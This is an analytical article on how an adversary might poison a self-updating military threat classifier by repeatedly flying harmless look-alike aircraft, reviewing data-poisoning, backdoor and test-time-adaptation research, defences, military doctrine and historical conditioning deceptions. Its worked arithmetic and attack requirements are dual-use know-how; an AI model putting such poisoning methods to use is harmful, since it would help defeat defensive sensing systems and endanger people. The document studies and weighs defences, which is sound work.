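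A single altered frog picture, meant to get an airplane classified as a frog, failed when all the network's layers were retrained. Retraining corrected the early layers, so the network's internal representation of the altered frog moved back among the frogs, and that of the airplane stayed among the airplanes. The attack worked only with about 50 altered pictures, made from different originals, each with a faint overlay of the target at up to 30% opacity. It then made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with atypical ones, which lie far from other examples of their class.

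The attacker in these experiments knew the network and its weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) showed how to craft images that also work against networks the attacker does not know. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch.

All three attacks required editing pixels to make a harmless item resemble the target in the model's internal representation. An adversary who flies real aircraft cannot edit the defender's recordings, but a harmless drone with the same airframe as the hostile one already resembles it. Retraining, which defeated the single altered frog, can separate the two drones only if the sensors measure a difference between them. Staging is easier than the image attacks in this respect, but it is harder in another because Shafahi and colleagues had to get only one picture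 misclassified, while staging has to change the result for a whole kind of aircraft, including any hostile examples already in the records.

A second analyst who checks the same recording will agree with the first. Review becomes useful when an analyst sees recordings in groups and can ask why 200 of the last 250 harmless examples show the same type of aircraft on the same route.

### Labels that the model assigns

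Analysts can label only a small part of what a radar records. A common remedy is semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and predicts labels for the rest. Predictions that are confident enough become pseudo-labels, and the model trains on them as if a person had supplied them. Labels therefore spread from the known examples to similar ones, and then to examples similar to those.

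Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, exploited this spreading. The attacker takes a labelled image x′ from the desired class and a target image x\* from another class, and adds a chain of unlabelled blends between them:

x(α) = (1 − α) × x′ + α × x\*, with α running from 0 to 1

The model soon learns the correct label for the known end of the chain. It then gives that label to the next blend, which is nearly identical, and so on until it reaches the target. In one training run, the model gave the label to the known end after about ten passes through the data and to the target after about 80. A lone poisoned image near the boundary does not have this effect, because the model gives it the correct label and the boundary hardly moves.

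The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% at 0.5%, across three image collections and the three most accurate training methods of the time. In a collection of 50,000 images, 0.1% is about 50 images. Each combination had only eight attempts, so the results for individual combinations are rough. In a larger series of 1,600 shortened training runs on one collection, 51% succeeded. An attacker who knew none of the labelled examples needed to control more of the data, and succeeded about half the time with 1%.

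More accurate training methods were easier to poison. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on the three most accurate methods and rarely on four older ones, probably because the more accurate methods learn more from unlabelled data. Increasing the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's success rate against MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but the rate against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

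Carlini made the chains digitally, by blending pixels or using an image generator. Someone limited to real objects would need aircraft of intermediate form, the same obstacle that slowed attacks on a moving average. The chain can be short if the harmless and hostile forms measure nearly the same. Carlini's chain also includes the target, whereas an adversary who stages harmless flights keeps the hostile aircraft at home until the strike.

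Whether pseudo-labels help such an adversary at all depends on which result the software stores. The silent aircraft in the opening example was about 90% likely to be non-aligned, yet it raised an alarm because a miss would have been so costly. There are at least three ways to turn a case like that into a training label:

- If the software stores the most probable class, the aircraft enters as harmless even while the alarm is sounding. Take the 100 records with 30 hostile aircraft. Every new aircraft of this kind now counts as harmless, including the hostile ones, so the alarm stops after 201 arrivals even if there is no adversary.
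- If it stores the alarm decision, each staged aircraft enters as a threat. The estimate rises and the attack backfires.
- If it stores only guesses above 95% confidence, which is the threshold in one of the methods that Carlini tested, an aircraft that is 70% likely to be harmless enters with no label. Staging then stalls, unless the adversary can build a chain from something that the classifier already accepts.

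Carlini also proposed a defence that records how the model's prediction for each unlabelled example changes from one training pass to the next. Predictions for ordinary examples are influenced by many other examples at once, while those for examples in a poisoned chain are influenced mainly by each other. The test separated the two groups perfectly whenever the attack had worked. Removing the poisoned examples and training again prevented the attack, though this meant training the model twice. Carlini still expected later attacks to defeat the defence.

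Near-duplicate photographs came closest to failing this test among the ordinary images. A radar is likely to record many near-duplicates, because both a survey aircraft that flies the same line every morning and a staged campaign produce them. The defence would probably flag both, and an analyst would have to tell them apart.

### Adaptation during use

Another way to cope with drift is test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to new conditions while it is working, without labels or separate retraining. This leaves the least opportunity to check the data, because the same input that the model is classifying also changes the model. It is not publicly known whether any fielded radar uses test-time adaptation.

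*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of the danger. Many networks rescale their internal values using the average and spread of the current batch of inputs, so the answer for one image depends on the others in its batch. The attacker altered 10 images in a batch of 200 to force a chosen wrong answer for another user's unaltered image. On a standard collection of corrupted photographs, this worked in at least 92.8% of trials for all six adaptation methods.

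Wu and colleagues gave the attacker large advantages: it knew the model's weights, could read every image in the batch and could alter its own images freely. Their attack acted mainly through the current batch, so a military equivalent would need harmless objects in the air alongside the hostile one, but no staging phase beforehand. To defend against the attack, they used a model already trained to resist altered images and blended the batch averages with fixed averages from the original training, giving the fixed ones 60% of the weight. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20% when the attacker controlled 10% of the batch.

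Later studies assumed a weaker attacker. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), the attacker could not choose when its samples appeared in the stream, but even a small share of poisoned samples damaged the model significantly. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) restricted the attacker further. The attacker knew only the model's starting weights, saw only its own inputs and shared the stream with honest users, though it still edited pixels. They concluded that models that adapt at test time are more robust than earlier work had suggested.

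The attack in *R.I.P.* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) is the closest published match to staging because it needs no edited pixels and no knowledge of the model. The attacker submits labelled images from one class, notes which ones the model gets wrong and submits those again. Each time, the model uses its wrong answer as a pseudo-label and becomes more confident in it. The attack occupied the input stream for a long time, running for 500 rounds with batches of 64 images.

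Both studies used the same collection of small corrupted images and tested some of the same adaptation methods. The table shows error rates with and without an attack. For the edited images, the rate with an attack is for the most damaging of seven attacks spread evenly through the stream.

| Adaptation method | Edited images (Su and colleagues) | Unedited images (Hoang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
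| TENT | 20% → 74% | not tested |
| EATA | 18% → 45% | 30% → 35% |
| CoTTA | 16% → 18% | 31% → 34% |
| ROID | 16% → 19% | 28% → 37% |

The set-ups differ, so only comparisons within each column are fair. ROID barely suffered from edited images but had the largest increase from unedited ones. A test with artificial noise therefore does not show that a model can withstand real, unaltered objects.

The two studies also reach different conclusions about augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each input. Su and colleagues list it as a promising defence, along with ignoring low-confidence guesses, averaging the weights over time and randomly restoring some original weights. Hoang and colleagues found that augmentation makes their attack effective, and that stronger augmentation makes the damage worse. The type of input probably explains the conflict. Random alterations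 can disrupt carefully computed noise, but training on altered copies of an ordinary image that the model has misjudged only reinforces the error. A staged aircraft carries no computed noise, so augmented copies of it would spread the harmless label to similar measurements, including those of the hostile form.

Even the attack by Hoang and colleagues differs from staging in two ways. Its images belong to the class that the attacker wants the model to miss, as if an adversary kept flying unarmed examples of the hostile drone. The attacker also sees the model's output for each image, whereas someone watching a radar from outside sees only whether the defenders react. But the attack had a harder goal than staging does, because it aimed for collapse, in which the model stops using a class altogether. Staging only requires the boundary to move, which happened in a simplified simulation without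 augmentation even though the model did not collapse.

Whether adaptation is worth this risk depends on the data. In tests by Hoang and colleagues on the image collection in the table, a frozen model had an error rate of 73%, worse than any adapting model under attack. On a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten, the frozen model had an error rate of 39%, better than every adapting model under attack. Average error rates can also mislead, because an adversary needs errors on only one kind of object, and the average can improve while errors on that kind increase. Updating the model more slowly and keeping its weights closer to their original values reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The only remedy Hoang and colleagues offer for a collapsed model is to reset it to its original weights, which the defender must have kept.

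Earlier attacks could be detected because they damaged the whole model or a whole class. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on inputs that carry a trigger, so other predictions look normal. This attack is stealthier than staging, but it depends on a planted trigger.

### Models that learn in stages

Continual learning falls between occasional retraining and constant adaptation. The model receives new data in successive portions, often called tasks, and should learn each one without losing what it learned before, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) states that earlier attacks on such models all tried to increase forgetting, and it proposes a different kind of attack.

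Staging can make a model forget what it learned about hostile aircraft even when the training data is correct. If every new portion contains harmless small aircraft and no hostile ones, the earlier learning is not refreshed and fades much like the decaying weights in the arithmetic above. Mixing old recordings of hostile aircraft into every update would counteract this, but some systems don't keep them, either to save space or because data rules forbid it.

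*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models of that type. Its attacker has access to the training data of a single task and never sees the trained model. The paper points out that most standard defences, such as removing outliers, assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. That assumption can fail for one portion of the history even when it holds for the whole. In the earlier example, the nine staged aircraft a week made up 69% of the traffic, so an outlier filter would be more likely to discard the genuine aircraft.

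*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) calls an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if that number stays fixed however long learning continues. A six-month campaign against a model with monthly updates poisons six tasks and then stops, so it counts as infrequent, even though it affects every update before the strike. Long-run guarantees would therefore be of little use in predicting how the classifier performs on the day of the strike. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the current model and its data and can change the recorded values directly, which is far more than a staged flight allows.

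There is little evidence from equipment more like a radar. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, survey radio systems whose encoders and decoders are trained networks. They argue from the design of these systems, without measuring an attack, that adaptation after deployment gives someone longer to influence a system, and that accumulated updates may gradually move its behaviour away from the original.

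### Misleading feedback in Gmail

The clearest case outside the laboratory of attackers trying to shift a learned boundary comes from e-mail. Google describes Gmail's spam protection as machine learning that relies on feedback from users. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to exploit this feedback by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not report whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

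Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) had already shown that a simpler filter could fail this way. The filter, SpamBayes, learns from its users' mail, and they made it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

The spammers in the Gmail campaigns used ordinary messages and many accounts, with no edited pixels or computed noise. They supplied false labels directly, whereas the sender of a staged aircraft supplies only the object and leaves the defender to label it correctly. The campaigns are good evidence that real adversaries will work repeatedly, over weeks, to move a classifier's boundary in their favour, but weaker evidence that they could do so with correctly labelled objects.

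Bursztein recommends three checks, and staging affects each of them differently:

- **Limit how much any one source can contribute.** A mail provider can count reports per account or network address. A radar crew often does not know who sent an aircraft, so the limit would have to apply to a type of aircraft or a route.
- **Compare the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic.** During a staging phase this traffic contains only harmless objects. The new version raises fewer false alarms on it, so the comparison would make a poisoned update look like an improvement.
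- **Require every new version to pass a fixed test set that includes known attacks.** This is the most useful of the three against staging, because the adversary's flights cannot change the test. It works only if the set contains hostile objects of the kind that the adversary is imitating.

### Operators who relax a filter

The last route needs no learning algorithm. Each time a staged flight raises an alarm, a crew goes to inspect a harmless object. After enough of these false alarms, someone raises the alert threshold or widens a filter, and the change takes effect immediately.

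The filter change can also be hard to undo. If the filter discards returns before the system stores them, later aircraft of that kind leave no recordings, whether they are harmless or hostile. Analysts who review the following month will see few detections along the coast and conclude that the change was right. The filter also removes the adversary's staged flights, so they can no longer influence the next training set, but by then the adversary doesn't need them to.

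Bursztein warns against letting user complaints trigger a penalty directly, and suggests first checking whether they are authentic and combining them with other signals. The same advice applies to a run of false alarms, which an outsider can also produce. A unit could require a second person to approve any relaxed setting, give the setting an expiry date and test it on old hostile recordings before using it. Storing the discarded returns would let analysts check later what the filter had removed.

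## What the attacker needs, and what tests on military sensors show

A staged campaign has five requirements, none of which involves breaking into a computer. The staged objects must match the later weapon in the features that the classifier uses, and the adversary needs some idea of what those features are. The defender's system must learn from its encounters with the objects, and the adversary must stage enough of them. The strike must also come before anyone corrects the system.

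### How demanding each requirement is

How hard it is to make a harmless object match the weapon depends on the sensor. A radar that measures speed, height and strength of reflection may give nearly the same readings for a survey drone and the same airframe with explosives inside. A close-range camera may show the difference.

A close match also reduces how much the adversary has to know about the classifier. If the adversary stages the same airframe that will later carry the weapon, almost every feature the classifier could use will match, except those the payload changes, such as weight or heat. A cheaper imitation works only if the adversary knows which features to imitate. But if the airframe is a known military type, an analyst may label it a threat no matter how many harmless flights it makes, so the method is better suited to types that civilians also fly.

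*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker with evasion. They trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy and attacked it with computed noise. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither the training data nor the network's design, and had to build a substitute model, still cut it to 18%. Secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, though they warn that the result may not hold for other models, and the image collection was unusually uniform. Staging probably depends even less on the network's design, because the adversary only has to guess which properties the sensors measure, so a defender would gain more from concealing an extra sensor than from concealing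 the network.

The adversary has the least control over whether the system learns from the encounters, and outsiders cannot see when the model is updated. The visible sign is that patrols stop coming out to inspect the aircraft, but patrols also stop for lack of fuel or because a commander orders them to hold back. An adversary could therefore spend a year staging flights for a model that is no longer being updated, though the flights would still show how the defender reacts.

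Each of the 201 staged objects in the counting example is one visit by an aircraft, and the same aircraft can visit many times, so the attacker needs far fewer than 201 aircraft. Three aircraft that each fly twice a week would complete the visits in 34 weeks, if no hostile aircraft appeared in the meantime. A defender who could recognise individual airframes might count each one only once, which would reduce the 201 records to three.

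The last requirement rules out a long series of attacks, so the attacker should expect only one surprise per campaign. After 201 staged objects the estimate is 0.0997, just below the alert threshold. A single hostile aircraft, correctly recorded, raises it to 31 ÷ 302, or about 0.103, and the alarms return. If the system updates after every object, only the first hostile aircraft avoids an alarm, but if it updates monthly, so does every other one that arrives before the next update. Staging more objects would keep the estimate below the threshold for longer, but a crew that has just seen an explosion will not wait for the software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix for a deceived model takes days to weeks and installing it takes hours. Noticing the deception could take any length of time, depending on luck and spot checks.

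### Tampering with the records instead

An adversary who could edit the defender's database would need far fewer changes. The table uses the same 100 records, 30 of them hostile, and the same threshold of 0.10.

| What the adversary does | Access needed | Changes needed to stop the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels hostile records as harmless | Permission to edit labels | 21 |
| Deletes hostile records | Permission to delete recordings | 23 |
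| Flies staged objects past the sensor | None | 201 |

Relabelling is about ten times as efficient because each change removes a hostile record and adds a harmless one. But it requires an intruder or an insider, and military networks have defences against both.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows how few changes a database attack might need on real sensor data. Dahme trained a small network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 clips from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the clips and trucks under 3%. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, the network classified about 96% of trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

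Dahme explains the unchanged accuracy by noting that failing completely on one class lowers accuracy by at most that class's share of the test data. The same limit applies to staging. If small, slow hostile aircraft make up 1% of the test recordings, a classifier that misses all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from its headline figure. The 48 clips were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. Misclassifying nearly every truck should have lowered the network's accuracy by two to three points, but accuracy did not fall. Either the network was already getting most trucks wrong, or it improved on other classes by enough to offset the loss. The heaviest attack relabelled 192 trucks, although the training set held only about 182. Dahme argues that radar classifiers for small drones have the same weakness, with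 "clutter" as the false label instead of "car", but tested only sound.

Dahme proposes that each stage of the training process sign its data cryptographically, so that any later edit breaks the signature. This would catch all 48 relabelled clips but none of the staged aircraft, because the deception happens in front of the sensor and the attacker never has to alter the recording.

### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

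The most relevant military experiment comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured square, called a patch, into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". A detector trained on this data should label every object in a patched image a military truck, wherever the patch is. They tested the attack on two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with nine patch sizes.

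| Detector | Training images poisoned | Patched test images misclassified as intended | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The F1 score combines missed and false detections into one number. Once the attack worked about half the time, the detector did so poorly on ordinary images that its owners would surely have noticed. The attack had done better on everyday photographs, where its inventors reported success rates of 49% and 76% with 30% of the images poisoned.

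The patch may not have caused the misclassifications. Liezenga and colleagues found that, in many cases, the detectors misclassified unpatched images as military trucks about as frequently as patched ones, or more so. From the false labels, the detectors had learned to associate the ordinary appearance of cars and tanks with the wrong class. Staging also relies on a classifier learning from ordinary appearance, but it has to make objects look harmless using true labels. In this test, the attack made objects look military and needed false labels on a large share of the data.

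Liezenga and colleagues also give a reason to doubt staging. They chose a patch attack partly because testing would expose a model that fails on a whole class with no patch present. Successful staging creates this fault, since the classifier then misses every hostile aircraft of one kind. The objection holds only if the defender's tests include hostile aircraft of that kind.

Their detection method, also called AutoDetect, looks for the patch. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly. The software measures the error in every 25-by-25-pixel area and flags the image if the largest error is high compared with errors in known clean images. On the military images, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one about 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.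 The best existing method they tested on the same images reached 90%, and it did much worse on the larger collections of everyday photographs.

On everyday photographs, AutoDetect did no better than guessing when the patch was 10 pixels wide, the size with the highest attack success rate against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning. Even if the false labels caused most of the errors, removing patched images would still help, because it would remove those labels too, but only where the patch is large enough to find. A photograph of a staged drone contains no patch, and Liezenga and colleagues themselves expect AutoDetect to do poorly against poisoning without patches.

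In earlier work, Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States also studied planted patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (2021) describes how they inserted a backdoor into a common object detector and developed a way to evaluate patches that fool a trained model. The backdoor shows that an attacker who can influence training can compromise such a detector, though only for inputs that carry the trigger.

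### Poisoning compared with evasion

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps University, tries to quantify which takes an adversary less effort, poisoning a model or disguising the weapon. The thesis imagines a defender who trains a vehicle classifier on correctly labelled images from the web. The attacker can either plant altered images there, with correct labels, or change the camouflage of the real vehicles.

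The simulation was much simpler. Strom generated two clusters of points on a plane and used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight line. For evasion, Strom measured how far a target point had to move to cross the line. For poisoning, Strom left the target in place and moved one training point until the line shifted past the target. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning move was on average 165 times as long as the evasion move. As a side effect, poisoning reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 77.5% of its original level.

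Much of that ratio comes from using a single training point. If only one of a hundred points moves, it has to move a hundred metres to shift their average by one metre. Staging instead adds hundreds of ordinary observations, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much effort staging takes, though it does explain why one staged flight achieves almost nothing.

The attacker in the simulation had perfect knowledge of the training data. An attacker who knew only the data's general distribution was at a considerable disadvantage. An attempt to repeat the comparison with a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, gave unreliable results. Strom concluded that the smallest possible attack is too fragile for practical use and that an attacker would need to exceed it by a comfortable margin. An adversary staging objects would need a margin too, because stopping at the 201st object relies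 on knowing the defender's records exactly.

None of these experiments retrained a model on objects that its own sensors had met, which is the central step in staging. They cover other parts of the attack:

| Study | Labels | Source of the poisoned examples | Works without a planted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues | False | Photographs, edited afterwards | Partly, as a side effect |
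| Dahme | False | Real recordings, relabelled afterwards | Yes |
| Strom | Unchanged | Simulated points, moved by the attacker | Yes |

### The case for scepticism

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They studied only evasion, not poisoning or decoys, but their tests were closer to field conditions than most.

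In the main test, researchers drove a Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had computed colourful patches to confuse three object detectors, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of each one. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when added digitally to images. Printed patches on the Jeep interfered with the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. A patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances.

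This failure does not apply to staged objects, because they do not depend on a pattern that can be lost. Distance may even help the adversary, because the sensor resolves less detail, which makes a harmless drone harder for the classifier to distinguish from a hostile one.

They also argue that a detector can follow a vehicle even if a patch hides it in 99% of video frames, because at 30 frames a second the detector still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But a classifier that has learned to treat a type of drone as harmless makes the same error in every frame, so further looks from the same sensor do not help much.

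A test on speech suggests that crude methods can reduce a system's accuracy more than computed ones. A speaker-identification system recognised Mandarin speakers 82% of the time. Carefully computed noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Staging is also crude, in that it takes no computation, but unlike static it is slow and indirect.

The strongest part of the RAND case concerns the attacker's alternatives, and it also applies to staging. Zhang and colleagues found that there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide something. An adversary who wants to get a drone past a coastal radar can fly lower, jam the radar or send more drones than the defence can handle, and none of these takes months of preparation or depends on the defender's update schedule. Staging is worth the trouble only if the defender now raises alarms for small, slow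 aircraft, learns from them, and would stop the attack if the alarm sounded. Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining different types of sensor, which would make staging harder.

Their advice on retraining is less safe to follow against staging. In one simulation, they added the bright reflections of small metal corners to vehicles in radar images. A detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after they retrained the detector on such images. They conclude that an attack on a model works only once if the defender discovers it, since retraining against a known example is easy. They add that decoys that cause false alarms would immediately give the defender examples to train on.

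Labeling decoys "not a threat" and retraining the classifier on them is sensible if the sensors can tell a decoy from the real weapon. If they can't, the defender has made the update that staging requires, and the classifier gives the real weapon the decoys' label. An ordinary decoy campaign could therefore become a staged one even if the adversary didn't plan it.

### What militaries and analysts say

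Chinese military writing treats an opponent's AI as a target. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, officers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) call this "counter-AI warfare" and divide it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. The attacks on data include slipping corrupted examples into an opponent's system and altering a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, and even its engine vibration, to mimic another vehicle. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among counter-AI techniques.

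Staging would combine two of these ideas, imitating another object's signature and corrupting training data, but the article does not describe anyone doing both together. Its main example is an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops. The other side's AI-assisted targeting directed fire at these false targets, which revealed that side's own guns, and it lost more than half of its firing units. The exercise shows that one side could make harmless objects look like threats, but the account does not report that the targeting system learned anything from them.

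Commercial products are better evidence on the matching requirement. Defense One reports that Chinese companies sell signature simulators, radar reflectors, multispectral camouflage and full-scale inflatable copies of radar vehicles. Companies that can make an inflatable resemble a radar vehicle could probably make a harmless object resemble a weapon. The fact that these products are on sale does not show whether they fool a modern classifier.

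Much of the doctrine comes from *PLA Daily*, which War on the Rocks cautions is the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, not an independent professional journal. Its articles are good evidence of what the leadership wants officers to think about, but not of what units can do.

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of adversaries' military AI, in peacetime if necessary. Conti proposes doing this under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action and requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. The essay gives his personal view, not US policy, and reports no operation.

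Conti prefers cyber intrusion and human agents, and rates a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme as the route most likely to succeed but also the riskiest. Both routes need the access described in the first two rows of the table on tampering. The closest idea to staging is "gradual and time-delayed poisoning", in which many small distortions accumulate without setting off an alarm. Conti claims only that corrupted data may make misidentification statistically more likely, and expects adversaries to check their data supply and look for anomalies. Conti also warns that the United States is exposed to the same methods because its military systems use open-source, commercial and foreign data.

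The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether the United States would breach the international rule against intervention in another state's affairs if it poisoned data used by Chinese AI. On its analysis, the answer depends on whether the corruption is meant to coerce, and depends little on whether the data is public or private.

The number of possible targets is growing. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write that AI analysis of large amounts of data opens the way to data corruption as a military strategy. They note that the US military has used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting sophisticated systems of their own. Attackers therefore have a stronger motive for poisoning than they did when Strom ran simulations in 2021. But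 staging works only if a system retrains on what its sensors record, and the spread of these systems does not show that any of them does.

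## Wartime precedents and the timing of the strike

Armed forces deceived human observers this way long before machine-learning classifiers existed. Small Wars Journal's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes deception as misleading an adversary into actions that serve the deceiver's goals. In conditioning, the deceiver wants the adversary to do nothing. The deceiver repeats a harmless event until the adversary stops reacting to it, then attacks under cover of the same event.

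Conditioning can lead an observer to think that an event is harmless, or the observer may still be suspicious but find it too burdensome to react every time. In a threat classifier, the first effect corresponds to a lower posterior probability of a threat, and the second to a higher alert threshold. The deceiver can repeat the whole event, as Egypt did in 1973, or start at a level too low to cause concern and increase it slowly, as Germany is said to have done with radar jamming in 1942.

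### Radar jamming before the Channel Dash

On the night of 11 February 1942, the German warships Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and Prinz Eugen left Brest, in western France, and headed for Germany through the English Channel. They had to pass Dover in daylight, within range of British coastal radar, so German stations jammed the radar with radio noise that hid the ships' echoes.

A sudden burst of noise would have been a warning. According to Byford, in *‘Executive Fuller!’*, an article in an RAF journal, the German air force's head of communications, General Martini, avoided this by making the jamming longer and stronger over two weeks. When British watch officers reported the unusual noise, colleagues dismissed them as "scaremongers". The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) also describes low-power jamming that began in early February and slowly grew stronger.

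In these accounts, people changed how they interpreted the radar screens, and none mentions a change to the British radar settings. The official naval history, online as ibiblio's *Coastal Warfare*, records that jamming began at about 9:20 on the morning of 12 February. Operators had seen intermittent jamming for some weeks, so they attached no particular significance to it until it became continuous an hour later. German fighters over the ships had been visible on radar since about 8:25, but such plots were common too. The official RAF history, also on ibiblio, adds that fighter controllers first took the fighters for air-sea rescue flights. Byford notes that the German air force had flown 450 rehearsal sorties in the preceding three weeks. These may have helped make the fighters look ordinary, whether or not anyone intended that.

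British commanders learned of the German ships at about 11:25, more than twelve hours after the ships had left Brest. The British attacks were hurried and uncoordinated, and Britain lost 42 aircraft. Mines damaged two of the ships, but nothing else did them much harm. The German naval staff nevertheless called the operation a tactical victory and a strategic defeat, because the ships had been a greater threat to Atlantic convoys when they were based at Brest.

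The popular story of a carefully graduated deception is uncertain. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says that the increase took three days, not two weeks. German naval papers quoted in *Unternehmen Cerberus*, a web history of the operation, point to a different plan. On 5 February the naval command in the west told the air force that the British recognised every use of jamming immediately. It wanted the jamming to start abruptly, once the ships were off Fécamp in Normandy, and the next day the two services agreed on this for the Straits of Dover. Officers would have been unlikely to argue this if they thought they were halfway through a successful conditioning campaign. The papers do not rule out earlier jamming by the air force on its own initiative, and the British did record weeks of interference. The safest conclusion is that British operators had become used to jamming,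 but it is uncertain how far Germany planned this.

Jamming also explains only a small part of the delay. The British lost perhaps two hours out of more than twelve by misreading the jamming and fighter plots. The official inquiry mainly blamed the failure of the night patrols and the lack of a morning reconnaissance flight. One patrol aircraft was within radar range of the ships for eight minutes and detected nothing. A second went home with a broken radar and was not replaced, and a third left early because of a fog forecast.

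Squadron Leader Bill Igoe was the first to work out what was happening, using a radar that the jammers did not cover. This new set at Dover, which worked at a much shorter wavelength than most, showed something moving north-east at 25 knots. Although the jamming had made noise seem normal, that speed was still unusual. When Igoe came on duty later that morning, he realised that it was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for rescue aircraft. He warned his headquarters and sent two Spitfires to look.

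### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

After the 1967 war, Israeli forces held the east bank of the Suez Canal. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but did not attack that year. He made more threats in 1972. By 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Intelligence During Yom Kippur War (1973)*, Israeli intelligence regarded his threats as empty.

Troop movements were harder to dismiss than speeches. Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the canal in 1973, and The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) credits Egypt with using deception and psychological pressure to make Israel complacent. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a war footing that spring after reports of an attack planned for mid-May, but the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, disagreed. No attack came then,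 which made the expensive precautions look unnecessary and Zeira look right.

In the autumn, Israel waited much longer before calling up its reserves, partly because its leaders expected a clear warning. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the US Secretary of Defense's office, reports that Dayan and Prime Minister Golda Meir counted on at least two days' notice, enough time to mobilise. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) shows that Elazar still put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front line. By then, five of the six senior intelligence analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read their agency's report did not know this.

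A highly placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, finally warned Israel that the attack would come the next day. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, the warning arrived at 4 a.m. on 6 October, ten hours before the firing began. Mobilisation started about five hours later, and the first reservists were only just reaching their bases when war broke out.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to conditioning. The main rival explanation is the Israeli "preconception" that Egypt would not start a war it expected to lose. In the usual version, as Shalom (2024) recounts it, Israeli commanders reasoned that Egypt would hold back because it could not bomb deep inside Israel. Zeira was already citing Egypt's military weakness to the government on 24 April, before the May alarm had proved false, so that alarm cannot have created the preconception, though it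 could have strengthened it.

The two explanations also work together, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that large manoeuvres always precede a war, and that Israel reacts if the probability of war reaches 10%:

| Prior probability of war | Chance of large manoeuvres when no war is coming | Probability of war once manoeuvres begin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
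| 2% | 50% | 4% |

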